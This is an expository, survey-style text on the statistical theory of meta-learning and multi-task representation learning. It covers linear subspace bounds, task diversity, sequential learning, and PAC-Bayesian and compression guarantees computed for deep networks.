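Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2021), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, use a method of moments, which averages a simple function of the data instead of fitting a model to each task. For standard normal inputs it works like this:

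1. For each example, compute the d × d matrix y²·xxᵀ. Inputs that point along β_t tend to have large labels, so they get the most weight.
2. Average these matrices over all nT examples. The expected value is a multiple of the identity matrix plus (2/T)·Σ_t β_tβ_tᵀ. The identity part stretches every direction equally, and the rest stretches only directions inside the subspace.
3. Take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the estimate of B.
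4. For a new task, compute the k estimated features of its m inputs and run ordinary least squares on them.

The method never solves a separate regression for each training task, so n can be far below d, but its squared error has an extra factor of k. If the β_t have length 1 and spread evenly over the subspace, step 2 stretches directions inside the subspace by only 2/k more than the others, while the random error of the average is of order √(d/(nT)). The error in the estimated subspace is roughly the random error divided by that difference in stretching, or k·√(d/(nT)). Its square is k²d/(nT), which is k times the kd/(nT) obtained by counting parameters.

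The other route is the joint training objective itself: minimise the squared error over B and all the heads together. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, bound the excess risk on a randomly drawn new task by a constant times

kd·log(κn)/(c·nT) + (k + log(1/δ))/m

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the training inputs across all directions. The number c measures how well the training inputs cover the new task's inputs, and it is 1 if all tasks have the same input covariance. The theorem agrees with the count apart from the logarithm. With n = 5,000, T = 1,000 and m = 50, and with constants and logarithms set to 1, the bound is 0.001 + 0.1, compared with 20 for learning the new task alone.

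The theorem requires n to be well above d, so it doesn't cover cities with 50 examples each. It also assumes we have found the exact minimum of an objective that isn't convex in B and the heads together. Thekumparampil et al. (2021), in *Statistically and Computationally Efficient Linear Meta-Representation Learning*, address both problems with a procedure that alternates between fitting the heads with B fixed and taking a gradient step on B with the heads fixed. The number of examples it needs per task grows only like a power of log d. Popular meta-learning methods such as ANIL, which adapts only the last layer of a network to each task, use the same idea.

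### Which power of k is right?

If the new task is fixed instead of random, the bound of Du and colleagues becomes k²d/(c·nT) + k²/(c·n) + k/m. The errors in the learned subspace may all lie in one direction. A randomly drawn head averages over the k directions, while a fixed head can put all its weight on that direction.

Tian, Gu and Feng (2023) establish the best possible rate in *Learning from Similar Linear Representations*. They compare the methods by the largest distance, across tasks, between the estimated and true coefficient vectors. Squaring their rates gives the excess risks in the table below, again without constants and logarithms.

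| Method | Excess risk on the worst task |
|---|---|
| Each task alone | d/n |
| Joint least squares | k²d/(nT) + k²/n |
| Method of moments | k²d/(nT) + k/n |
| Alternating minimisation | k²d/(nT) + k/n |
| Spectral method of Tian and colleagues | kd/(nT) + k/n |
| Lower bound for any method | kd/(nT) + k/n, or d/n if that is smaller |

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan had already proved a lower bound for recovering the subspace. The lower bound in the table is for the coefficients themselves, and Tian and colleagues believe it is the first of its kind. Their spectral method, which takes the common directions from the singular vectors of a matrix, matches this bound, so the simple count of unknowns gives the right rate. For the 1,000 cities with 50 examples each, the method of moments gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 instead of 0.2, but 0.6 is still 33 times better than learning alone.

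### Task diversity

Suppose k = 2 and the subspace is spanned by a size direction u₁ and a quietness direction u₂. In every training city, rents depend only on size, so every β_t equals u₁. Joint training finds u₁, but the other column of the estimated B can be anything. In 1,000 dimensions, an arbitrary direction is almost perpendicular to u₂. If rents in a new city depend only on quietness, predictions from the learned features are hardly better than predicting zero, even with infinitely many training cities and examples from each.

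Tripuraneni and colleagues turned this into a general condition in their 2020 paper. Take any candidate representation h′ and give each task the best head for it. Let A(h′) be the average excess risk over the T training tasks, and let W(h′) be the largest excess risk over all the new tasks we want to cover. The training tasks are (ν, η)-diverse if every h′ in the class satisfies

W(h′) ≤ A(h′)/ν + η

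In the example, if h′ consists of u₁ and a useless direction, then A(h′) = 0 and W(h′) > 0, so no positive ν works when η = 0.

The proof of the bound for a new task is short once we have this definition. Joint training makes A small for the learned representation, at most about √(C(H)/(nT)) + √(C(F)/n). Diversity converts that into a limit on W, and fitting the new head adds its own cost. The total is

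(1/ν)·( √(C(H)/(nT)) + √(C(F)/n) ) + √(C(F)/m) + η

The diversity factor therefore multiplies the terms in the bound for both the training heads and the representation. Unlike Maurer and colleagues' paper, this paper also assumes that the true representation and heads belong to the classes H and F.

For linear heads, ν is, up to a constant, the smallest eigenvalue of (1/T)·Σ_t w_tw_tᵀ. If the heads have length 1, the k eigenvalues sum to 1, so ν is at most about 1/k, and it reaches that value only when the heads spread evenly across the k directions. For logistic regression, the representation term is (1/ν)·√(dk²/(nT)), or k²·√(d/(nT)) in the best case. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, reducing the best-case term to 0.1 takes 62.5 million training examples across all tasks, whereas 50,000 are enough in the squared-error count. Most of the difference comes from the slow 1/√(nT) rate, which is unavoidable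 with the general argument.

Partial failures are more likely in practice than total ones. Suppose 99 in every 100 cities care only about size and one cares only about quietness. Then ν is 0.01 instead of the ideal 0.5, and the representation term is 50 times larger. Under the slow rate, offsetting this takes 2,500 times as much data. In the argument of Du and colleagues, the same eigenvalue appears inside the fast rate, so 50 times as much data is enough. This is closer to what we'd expect, since only 1% of the cities carry information about quietness, against half in the balanced case.

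Whether the training tasks are diverse enough depends on which new tasks we want to cover. If rents in all future cities also depend only on size, the original set of cities is diverse enough. Outside the linear case, it can be hard to show that ν is large. Tripuraneni and colleagues study a model in which the representation is a single direction and each head is an arbitrary increasing curve. They prove that ν ≥ 1/T for new tasks whose curve is close to a weighted average of the training curves, using the fact that no single task's excess risk can exceed T times the average. With ν = 1/T, the bound on the representation term grows with T, but so does the set of new tasks it covers.

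### Where the common input distribution comes in

The definition of diversity relies on old and new tasks sharing one input distribution. A(h′) measures errors on the training inputs, and W(h′) measures them on the new task's inputs. If the two input distributions differ, h′ can match the true representation wherever the training inputs fall and be wrong elsewhere, however diverse the heads are.

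The method of moments makes an even stronger assumption, that the inputs have identity covariance. If task t instead has input covariance Σ_t, the identity part in step 2 becomes a multiple of Σ_t, which stretches some directions more than others. The leading eigenvectors may then be the directions in which flats vary most, whether or not those affect the rent.

Du and colleagues need less for linear features. Their condition is that, in every direction, the variance of the training inputs is at least c times the variance of the new task's inputs. In symbols, Σ_t ⪰ c·Σ_new. It only has to hold for a constant fraction of the training tasks. The role of c is clearest in the steps of the proof:

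1. The learned solution fits the training data at least as well as the true one, so the two can differ only as far as the learned one can fit noise. Summed over all the training inputs, the squared difference between their predictions is at most of order kT + kd·log(κn).
2. This total also limits how much of each task's true signal no head can reproduce from the learned features.
3. Because n is well above d, the sample covariance of each training task is close to Σ_t, so the limit carries over from the sampled inputs to the whole input distribution.
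4. At this point each task's shortfall is measured with its own Σ_t. The condition lets us replace every Σ_t with Σ_new, at the cost of a factor 1/c.
5. With one covariance for all tasks, the heads factor out of the sum. Diversity then turns a small total into a small shortfall in each of the k directions.
6. The new task's m examples determine its head, which adds k/m.

Step 4 relies on input overlap. Without it, the tasks' shortfalls are measured on different inputs, so we can't add them up to bound the shortfall on a new task. If all tasks share an input distribution, then c = 1 and the step doesn't loosen the bound.

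As c falls, the representation term grows like 1/c. With d = 1,000, k = 5, n = 5,000 and T = 1,000, it is 0.001/c, or 0.1 at c = 0.01. The theorem also requires c·n ≥ m, and m must be well above k, so it stops applying when c gets near k/n = 0.001. At c = 0, there is a direction in which the new inputs vary and the training inputs don't. We can add any multiple of that direction to a column of B without changing any training prediction. This can ruin predictions on the new task even if no true feature uses the direction, because the learned features may contain a large irrelevant component.

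The condition can hold even when the new task shares no inputs with the training tasks. Suppose every coordinate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability in the training tasks. In the new task, every coordinate is independently 0 with probability 3/4, and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. The two sets of inputs have no point in common, but both have the identity as covariance, so c = 1. This works because knowing a linear function on one set determines it on the other.

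Nonlinear representations don't extrapolate in this way, so for them Du and colleagues again assume a common input distribution. The bound has the same form, but kd is replaced by a Gaussian-based measure of the representation class's capacity. The later *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* allows the input distributions to differ.

Du and colleagues also drop the limit of k features and instead penalise the size of B and the heads, assuming a common covariance Σ. Their bound resembles the linear bound of Maurer and colleagues, but the representation term is divided by √(nT) instead of √T. To get this improvement, they assume that the new task's coefficient vector comes from a normal distribution whose covariance is the average of β_tβ_tᵀ over the training tasks. This is another form of diversity assumption, because the new task can only use directions that the training tasks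 used, and in proportion to how much they used them.

### Tasks that arrive one at a time

Diversity is a property of the whole set of training tasks, so it isn't much help if the tasks arrive in sequence and we have to solve each one before we see the next. Wang and colleagues study this case and let an adversary choose the sequence. The learner must reach an excess risk of at most ε on every task. It keeps a current representation and does the following for each new task:

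1. Freeze the representation and fit a head to a small sample, whose size depends only on C(F).
2. If the training error is within 3ε/4 of the lowest risk attainable on the task, keep the predictor and move on.
3. Otherwise, draw a larger sample, store it, and retrain the representation jointly on the stored samples from this and earlier failed tests.

If only size matters in every city, the test keeps passing and the learner never has to learn about quietness. If quietness matters in a later city, the test fails and the learner updates. The guarantee therefore doesn't need task diversity.

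The number of samples needed depends on how often the test can fail, which the task-eluder dimension limits. This dimension is the length of the longest list of tasks in which each task is new relative to those before it. A task is new if some representation has excess risks that sum to at most ε on the earlier tasks, with suitable heads, but has excess risk above ε/2 on this task with every head. For linear features with linear or logistic heads, the dimension is at most of order k·log(1/ε), however long the sequence of tasks is.

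The definition sums the excess risks, and this matters. Wang and colleagues prove that if each earlier task could have an excess risk of up to ε on its own, an infinite list of new tasks would exist even for noiseless linear classification.

For these linear models, the sequential method needs on the order of (kT + dk³)/ε² examples in total over all T tasks, up to logarithms. With d = 1,000 and k = 5, this is 5T + 125,000 in units of 1/ε². Separate regressions at the same slow rate need about 1,000T, so the sequential method needs fewer examples from about 126 tasks on. At 10,000 tasks, it needs 175,000 against 10 million. Its memory for stored samples stays bounded as T grows.

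This approach still assumes a common input distribution, though Wang and colleagues say that with some care it extends to different, well-conditioned distributions. The learner must also know each task's noise level, or an upper limit on it, because otherwise it can't tell from a small sample whether a high error comes from noise or from bad features. Wang and colleagues prove that in linear regression with unknown noise, telling these apart takes at least on the order of √d examples, even if the current features miss most of the signal.

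They tested the algorithm on sequences of 50 tasks. In synthetic logistic regression with d = 10, the number of representation updates closely followed k:

| k | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

In the last cell, the learner seems to have met its target without finding the full subspace. These runs used smaller samples than the theorem requires.

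In a test on handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer had to tell one digit from five others in each task. The learner updated its representation 4.9 times on average and kept the error below the 5% target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional network with over 11 million parameters needed 8.0 updates on average and stayed below a 15% target. I'd expect few updates in both tests, because there are only ten possible positive classes and the tasks draw on the same pool of images. These results are therefore weak evidence about sequences whose tasks have less in common.

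### Subspaces that are only similar

Everything so far requires the β_t to lie in exactly the same subspace. Tian and colleagues give each task its own k-dimensional subspace and require only that each is within a distance s of a central one, where s is the sine of the largest angle between the two. A fraction q of the tasks may be outliers with arbitrary data. The distance between the estimated and the true coefficient vector, on the worst task that isn't an outlier, is then at most of order

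- √(kd/(nT)) + √(k/n) + s + √(qk) for the spectral method
- k·√(d/(nT)) + k/√n + √k·s + q·k^(3/2)·√(d/n) for a penalised version of joint least squares

Neither is ever worse than the √(d/n) of learning alone, up to logarithms. The lower bound is √(kd/(nT)) + √(k/n) + s + q·k/√n, with the same cap. For d = 1,000, k = 5, n = 5,000 and T = 1,000, without constants or logarithms, the formulas give:

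| s | q | Spectral | Penalised | Lower bound | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Without outliers the spectral method is optimal, and its advantage over learning each task alone disappears when s reaches about 0.38, an angle of 23 degrees. Beyond that, no method can gain from sharing. With outliers the penalised method does better in this example, but its upper bound is still three times the lower bound, and it isn't clear which of the two is loose.

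Tian and colleagues describe the penalised method in two steps. The first fits all tasks jointly, each with its own subspace, and penalises the distance between each task's subspace and a central one. The second refits each task's coefficient vector on that task's data, with a penalty for moving away from the first estimate. Both penalties are proportional to the distance, not its square, so a task near the centre can end up exactly on it, while an outlier has limited influence on the centre. If a task's own data strongly contradict the joint estimate, the second step moves the estimate back towards the single-task solution, which gives the cap.

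The same work estimates k, instead of assuming it is known, by counting the singular values that exceed a threshold. The estimate is reliable only if s is small, since a large s makes extra directions look like real features.

In this theory, the input distribution can differ between tasks, but every task's inputs must have a variance between two fixed limits in every direction. This assumption implies the condition of Du and colleagues, with c at least the ratio of the lower limit to the upper. The theory also requires n to be at least of order d + log T. It allows the subspaces to differ a little, but excludes tasks whose inputs lie in separate subspaces, because each task's inputs must spread over all d directions.

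## Deep networks: PAC-Bayesian and compression bounds computed on real tasks

Counting unknowns works for linear features because a learner can collect more examples than there are unknowns. Deep networks usually have far more weights than training examples. One network in the experiments below, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, has 5,526,346 weights, and each task has about n = 1,250 images. At 32 bits per weight, the class contains 2 to the power of 177 million networks, so its capacity C, the natural logarithm of that number, is about 123 million. The bound for a finite class allows the risk to exceed the training error by about √(C/(2n)), which is about 220 here, so the bound is vacuous.

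The number is so large because this kind of bound treats all networks in the class alike, including those that have memorised random labels. A PAC-Bayesian penalty can be small for the networks that training finds in practice. A bound is non-vacuous if it is below 1, but a bound of 0.9 on a yes/no task is still worse than the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip, so the table below also gives the error rate of guessing.

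### A prior, a posterior and a penalty

Before seeing any data, we fix a prior P, a probability distribution over models. After training, we choose a posterior Q, another distribution over the same models, and predict by drawing a model from Q. The training error R̂(Q) and the risk R(Q) are averages over models drawn from Q. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over models f drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and large if Q gives high probability to models that had a tiny prior probability.

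David McAllester proved the first bounds of this kind in 1998. A sharper one, from 2004, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

n · kl( R̂(Q) | R(Q) ) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)

Here kl(q|p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are. The proof has three steps:

1. For one fixed model, n·kl(R̂|R) is rarely large. The average of its exponential over random training sets is at most 2√n.
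2. We fixed P without looking at the data, so the same limit holds for a model drawn from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of the exponential over P is then at most 2√n/δ.
3. For any function g, the average of g under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under P. Taking g to be n·kl(R̂|R) gives the bound.

The prior doesn't have to be a good guess. A poor one makes the penalty large, but the bound still holds.

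Both rates follow from the left side of the inequality. Since kl(q|p) is at least 2(p − q)², the risk exceeds the training error by at most √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)), which is the slow rate. If the training error is zero, kl(0|p) is at least p, so the risk is at most (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n, which is the fast rate. If the training error is not zero, a computer can find the largest risk that satisfies the inequality.

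We can also relate the divergence to the number of bits needed to describe a model. Suppose a code describes each model by a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. We can then give a model with an L-bit description a prior probability of 2^(−L), because these probabilities add up to at most 1. If the posterior puts all its weight on the trained model, and that model has an L-bit description, the divergence is L·ln 2. So a network with millions of weights can have a useful bound if a few hundred bits are enough to describe it.

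### Sharing the cost of a prior

With several tasks, we can learn the prior itself. We fix a hyper-prior, which is a distribution over priors, and after training choose a hyper-posterior, another distribution over priors, along with a posterior Q_t for each task. The total penalty is

KL(hyper-posterior ‖ hyper-prior) + Σ_t E[ KL(Q_t ‖ P) ]

where the expectation is over priors P drawn from the hyper-posterior. For T tasks with n examples each, we divide this penalty by nT. The sum has the same shape as C(H) + T·C(F), because the tasks pay for the prior once between them, and each also pays for its own deviation from it.

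For example, suppose the models are weight vectors and all the distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, taken as the unit of distance. The divergence between two of them is then half the squared distance between their centres. Suppose a common point lies at distance 10 from the origin, and 20 tasks have centres at distance 1 from that point, each perpendicular to the line joining it to the origin. With a fixed prior at the origin, each task contributes (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, for a total of 1,010. With a learned prior centred on the common point, the centre contributes 50 and each task 0.5, for a total of 60. These totals ignore terms that depend only on the spreads.

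*PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a learned prior in the same way to identify a new system from a short run of observations. Its bound is informative only if the model fitted to the first part of the run also fits the rest.

A guarantee for future tasks needs a further term, because the training tasks are a sample from the environment. Zakerinia and Lampert first bound the average risk q on the training tasks, then apply the single-task inequality again with each task playing the part of one example. The risk p on a new task then satisfies

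T · kl(q|p) ≤ KL_env + ln(4√T/δ)

where KL_env is the penalty for choosing the learning algorithm, such as a prior, on the basis of the training tasks. Suppose the average risk on the training tasks is 0.10, δ is 0.05 and KL_env is zero. With 30 tasks, the guarantee for a new task is only 0.38, however many examples each task has. With 1,000 tasks it is 0.14. If all the risks are small, the error shrinks like 1/n + 1/T, compared with 1/√n + 1/√T for the older slow-rate bounds.

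### Networks in a shared random subspace

Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert, in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, computed such bounds for real networks. They built on the observation that a network trained on a single task can still reach most of its usual accuracy if we freeze its D starting weights θ₀ and train only a few numbers that move the weights along random directions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of directions that gives 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training.

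For T tasks, their method learns the directions as well:

1. Fix θ₀ and k random matrices Ω₁, …, Ω_k, each with D rows and l columns.
2. Train k shared vectors v_j of length l, together with a vector α_t of length k for each task. The weights for task t are θ₀ + Σ_j α_tj·Ω_j·v_j.
3. Group the learned numbers into a few clusters, replace each number by the centre of its cluster, and retrain briefly.
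4. Write down the cluster centres, and then the cluster of every number in a code that uses fewer bits for common clusters. One code covers the coordinates of all the tasks together.

The subspace lies in the space of weights, so k here counts shared directions in which the weights can change, not features. The method trains lk shared numbers and k more for each task, an average of lk/T + k per task. The amortised intrinsic dimension is the smallest such average at which the method reaches the 90% target.

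If the whole description takes L bits, the average risk exceeds the average training error by at most

√( (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2nT) )

and a kl version gives a fast rate. L also includes the bits that specify settings chosen by looking at the data, such as k and l. The guarantee applies to the compressed networks.

One experiment uses 30 digit-recognition tasks with 2,000 images each, and each task shuffles 200 of the pixels in its own way. The networks have 21,840 weights. A task learned alone needs 400 directions, while the joint method, with l = 65 and k = 10, uses 950 numbers for all 30 tasks, or about 32 per task. The shared vectors take 2,323 bits and the coordinates of the 30 tasks take 508 bits, an average of 94 bits per task, compared with 855 when each task is learned alone. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.128. Adding the training error of 0.101 gives a bound of 0.23, which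 the kl version lowers to 0.196.

The table gives results for all the experiments, using the kl version of the joint bound. The last column is the error rate of a uniform random guess.

| Tasks and network | Weights | T × n | Trained numbers per task, alone / jointly | Bound, alone / jointly | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shuffled pixels; convolutional | 21,840 | 30 × 2,000 | 400 / 32 | 0.61 / 0.20 | 0.90 |
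| Digits, permuted labels; convolutional | 21,840 | 30 × 2,000 | 300 / 167 | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Income from census data; fully connected | 11,810 | 60 × 900 | 50 / 10 | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment of product reviews; fully connected | 13,730 | 60 × 2,000 | 50 / 10 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Split-CIFAR10; convolutional | 121,182 | 100 × 453 | 200 / 12 | 0.87 / 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Split-CIFAR10; vision transformer | 5,526,346 | 30 × 1,248 | 200 / 27 | 0.66 / 0.28 | 0.67 |
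| Split-CIFAR100; convolutional | 128,832 | 100 × 450 | 1,500 / 36 | 0.99 / 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Split-CIFAR100; vision transformer | 5,543,716 | 30 × 1,250 | 550 / 100 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.90 |

Each task is a region in the census data and a product in the reviews. A split-CIFAR10 task contains images from three randomly chosen classes of the ten, and a split-CIFAR100 task contains images from ten of the 100 classes.

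All the bounds are below 1, and the joint bound beats guessing in every row, but the single-task bound is no better than guessing in four of the eight rows. Some of the joint bounds are still high because the training error is high. For the convolutional network on split-CIFAR100, the training error is 0.627 and the penalty adds about 0.2.

The saving is smallest for the digits with permuted labels, although these tasks have the same kind of images and need the same features. The code uses about 160 bits per task on coordinates. A code designed for these tasks could store one digit recogniser for all of them and a 22-bit permutation of the ten labels for each. The amortised dimension is therefore an upper limit that depends on the chosen form of sharing, as Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert point out.

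They also used the learned directions for a new task. They froze these directions, added a few random ones in case the shared ones missed something, and trained only the coordinates. The learned directions come from other tasks' data, so they belong to the prior and add nothing to the penalty. The bound was 0.28 for the transformer on split-CIFAR10, against 0.70 for learning from scratch, and 0.50 against 0.58 for the permuted digits. This guarantee covers one new task after training on its own examples, so it needs no task environment and no environment term.

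### Tasks with different amounts of data

These bounds assume that every task has the same number of examples. The slow-rate bound extends easily to unequal sizes n_t, with their harmonic mean in place of n. For the fast-rate bound, the same argument works only with the smallest size in place of n. In his lecture slides *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning*, Lampert (2025) comments "that can't be right" on this result, because the bound would stay the same even if all the other tasks had unlimited data.

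The problem is in step 1 of the PAC-Bayesian proof, which requires the exponential of the kl term to have a bounded average. Suppose every task has the same tiny error rate μ, and the smallest task has n_min examples. With probability μ^n_min, the model gets all of that task's examples wrong. The average of the T training errors is then at least 1/T, and kl(1/T | μ) is about (1/T)·ln(1/μ). Multiplying the kl term by λT and taking the exponential gives about μ^(−λ), so this event contributes about μ^(n_min − λ) to the average. If λ is larger than n_min, that contribution grows without limit as μ shrinks.

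Zakerinia and Lampert avoid this by giving each task its own kl term, weighted by its own size:

Σ_t n_t · kl( R̂_t | R_t ) ≤ KL_total + ln(1/δ) + Σ_t ln(2√n_t)

KL_total is the shared penalty from before. The terms on the left are all nonnegative, so each is at most the whole right side. Suppose the right side is 50 and two tasks both have zero training error. The risk is at most 0.5% for a task with 10,000 examples and 39% for a task with 100. The guarantee is weak for the small task, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee for the large one. Separating the tasks adds the last sum, which is about 4 nats (6 bits) per task at 1,000 examples.

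To bound the average risk, a computer searches for the largest average that satisfies the inequality. The problem doesn't arise for the sample-centric risk, which weights tasks by their size, because every example counts equally. Its penalty is divided by the total number of examples.

The first test used linear classifiers on 953 product-review tasks with between 102 and 22,530 examples each (harmonic mean 860). The average training error was 0.214, and the bound on the task-centric risk was 0.71 with the smallest task size, 0.388 with the slow rate and 0.380 with the new inequality. Some of the label was then leaked into the features to make the tasks easier. Once this had lowered the training error to 0.011, the slow-rate bound was 0.187 and the new one was 0.136.

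The second test used unequal versions of split-CIFAR10 and split-CIFAR100, with the shared-subspace method and a pretrained vision transformer of about 5.5 million weights.

| Bound on the average risk | Split-CIFAR10 | Split-CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task-centric, slow rate | 0.307 | 0.595 |
| Task-centric, fast rate with the smallest size | 0.347 | 0.616 |
| Task-centric, new kl inequality | 0.272 | 0.591 |
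| Sample-centric, slow rate | 0.300 | 0.595 |
| Sample-centric, new kl inequality | 0.265 | 0.593 |

On split-CIFAR100 the fast rate barely improves on the slow rate, because it only helps when the training error is small. Combining the first type of inequality with a second lowered the task-centric figure for split-CIFAR10 slightly further, to 0.270.

### Information-theoretic bounds

Related bounds replace the divergence from a prior with mutual information, which measures how much the learned parameters reveal about the training data. They bound the gap between risk and training error averaged over random training sets, so they don't give a guarantee for the particular training set we have.

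The information can be infinite when a deterministic algorithm outputs exact real numbers. Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) build on a known remedy in *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization*. They imagine drawing tasks and examples in pairs and flipping a coin to decide which member of each pair to train on. The parameters can then contain at most one bit of information about each coin flip. The paper's tightest bounds use only the difference between the losses on the two members of a pair.

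If the loss is 0 or 1 and the training error is zero, the average information in bits about these coin flips equals the risk on new tasks. This is because a wrong answer on one member of a pair shows that it was the unused one, which reveals one bit, while two right answers reveal nothing. Unlike a code length, which depends only on the trained networks, this quantity requires losses on examples outside the training set, and we could use those losses to estimate the risk directly. In experiments that treated each class of a digit or photograph collection as a task, the bounds followed the measured gap closely as T and n grew, as we'd expect from quantities so close to the test error.

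Wen and colleagues also report a rate of 1/√(nT) for new tasks, where analyses that handle tasks and examples in separate steps give 1/√T + 1/√n. The faster rate can't hold in every environment. In an extreme case from Maurer and colleagues, each task is a single input with a single label, so its n examples are identical. If the labels of 20 such tasks are coin flips, a learner with a million unrelated predictors will probably find one that fits all 20, and the generalisation gap is then close to one half whatever n is. The version of the bound that divides the information in the whole training set by nT puts the gap at no more than 0.59/√n, or 0.06 at n = 100, which is false. The paper's other version treats each example separately and stays at about 0.59, because the n copies within a task all carry the same information.

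### Choosing features that allow simple heads

In most of the theory so far, more training data make the learned representation more accurate but don't change the rate at which the error falls with m, the number of examples of the new task. Practitioners find that networks pretrained on more data also improve faster with each new example. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* derives such an effect.

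In regression with heads of adjustable complexity J, for example the number of non-zero weights, the error on the new task is the sum of an approximation error, due to what heads of complexity J can't express, and an estimation error of about J·ln(m)/m. If the approximation error falls like J^(−2α), the best J gives a total error of about (m/ln m)^(−β), with β = 2α/(2α + 1). A representation that makes the tasks simpler has a larger α. β is 2/3 for α = 1 and 4/5 for α = 2.

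The method therefore searches for the representation under which the hardest training task needs the simplest head. It estimates the complexity a task needs by raising J until a further increase changes the fitted predictions by no more than noise would. With enough training tasks, the exponent falls short of the best achievable β by at most order 1/(ln n)^γ, for some γ between 0 and 1. Even with γ = 1, going from a thousand to a million examples per training task only halves this bound.

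The theorem also assumes that the class of representations satisfies two conditions on its capacity, and no one has yet found a concrete class that does. The paper's experiments test a simpler idea by adding a penalty on the size of the network's weights to four standard meta-learning methods, which are trained on one image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The penalty lowered test error, but the size of the weights is only a stand-in for the complexity in the theorem.

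### How much of the saving comes from the tasks?

The vision transformers in the split-CIFAR experiments start from weights trained on ImageNet. Those weights are part of the prior, so the bound doesn't include the bits needed to describe them. On split-CIFAR10, the transformer needs 200 directions to reach 80% accuracy on a single task. A convolutional network with a random start needs the same number to reach 63%, although it has 46 times fewer weights. The comparison is rough because the convolutional network had 453 images per task and the transformer had 1,248. No experiment trains the transformer from a random start, so we can't tell how many bits pretraining saves.

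However, the gain from sharing doesn't depend on pretraining. Joint training cuts the description length from 542 to 65 bits per task for the convolutional networks on split-CIFAR10, and from 861 to 162 for the transformer, where the shared bits are spread over 30 tasks instead of 100.

I put more weight on how the tasks were made. Two random split-CIFAR10 tasks have at least one class in common 71% of the time, and with 30 tasks each class appears in nine on average. One ten-class classifier would serve all 30 tasks if its outputs were renamed for each. In split-CIFAR100, two tasks have a class in common 67% of the time. The other experiments also take all their tasks from one source, either a set of digits, a census or a body of reviews. Even the shuffled-pixel tasks leave about three quarters of each image unchanged. The theorems hold for any set of tasks, with or without input overlap,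 but these experiments show short joint descriptions only for tasks that have a lot in common.

If the tasks have nothing in common, the shared subspace needs one direction per task, and each direction is as hard to describe as a whole single-task solution. The amortised dimension is then the single-task dimension plus the number of tasks T, so 30 tasks that need 400 numbers each when learned separately would need 430 each. Lampert notes that this loss can be avoided by leaving the shared part of the code empty, which gives back independent learning, and that one extra bit at the start of the code is enough to mark which scheme is used.

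A joint code can be shorter than separate codes even when the tasks are unrelated. In a census example with 60 tasks and five coordinates each, coding all 300 coordinates together took 1,124 bits, while coding each task separately took 2,591. Part of this saving comes from listing the cluster centres once instead of 60 times. That only requires the coordinates to have similar sizes, so it isn't evidence that the tasks are related. A learned prior also helps a little. If the 20 weight vectors from the earlier example were at distance 10 from the origin in perpendicular directions, a prior centred on their average would lower the total penalty from 1,000 to about 952, a reduction smaller than the penalty for one task.

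## Tasks whose inputs lie in separate regions

The split-CIFAR tasks have many images in common, so those experiments can't show how a joint bound behaves when tasks share no inputs. We can work this out exactly for linear tasks. When their inputs don't overlap, one shared feature can suit every task perfectly without reducing the amount of data needed.

### One feature for unrelated tasks

Suppose the inputs of task t are vectors of length 1 in an r-dimensional subspace V_t, and the subspaces of different tasks are perpendicular, so the input dimension d is at least rT. The correct prediction for an input x of task t is u_t·x, where u_t is a vector of length B in V_t. For example, 100 firms might use the same form with 10,000 entries, where each firm fills in its own block of 100, leaves the rest at zero, and wants to predict something from its block.

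Add up the target vectors to get s = u_1 + … + u_T. They are perpendicular, so s has length B√T. Now take the single feature h(x) = v·x, where v = s/(B√T) has length 1. If x comes from task t, every other target vector is perpendicular to x, and so

h(x) = (u_t·x)/(B√T)

Multiplying by B√T gives the correct prediction, so a representation with k = 1 works for all T tasks, and the tasks even share the same head.

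This looks like an ideal case for the subspace bound of Maurer and colleagues, which rewards a small k. But the bound also contains the largest head weight, which is now B√T instead of B. The trace norm is 1 because the inputs have length 1. If each task's inputs spread evenly over its subspace, the operator norm is 1/(rT), because only one input in T lies in any given subspace. The two main terms become

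- representation: c₁·B√T·√(1/(nT)) = c₁·B/√n
- head: c₂·B√T·√(1/(rTn)) = c₂·B/√(rn)

T cancels from both terms. The standard bound for learning one task alone is of order B/√n, so joint training has the same rate. With r = 100, B = 10, n = 400 and constants of 1, the two terms add up to 0.55, compared with 0.5 for learning alone, whether there are 100 firms or a million.

Using more features doesn't help. If we divide the tasks into k equal groups with one feature each, the head weight falls to B√(T/k), but the representation term rises to c₁·B·√(k/n). A 2013 bound by Maurer and Pontil has a factor of √(k·ln(nT)) instead of k, so it gives 2B·√(ln(nT)/n) however many groups there are.

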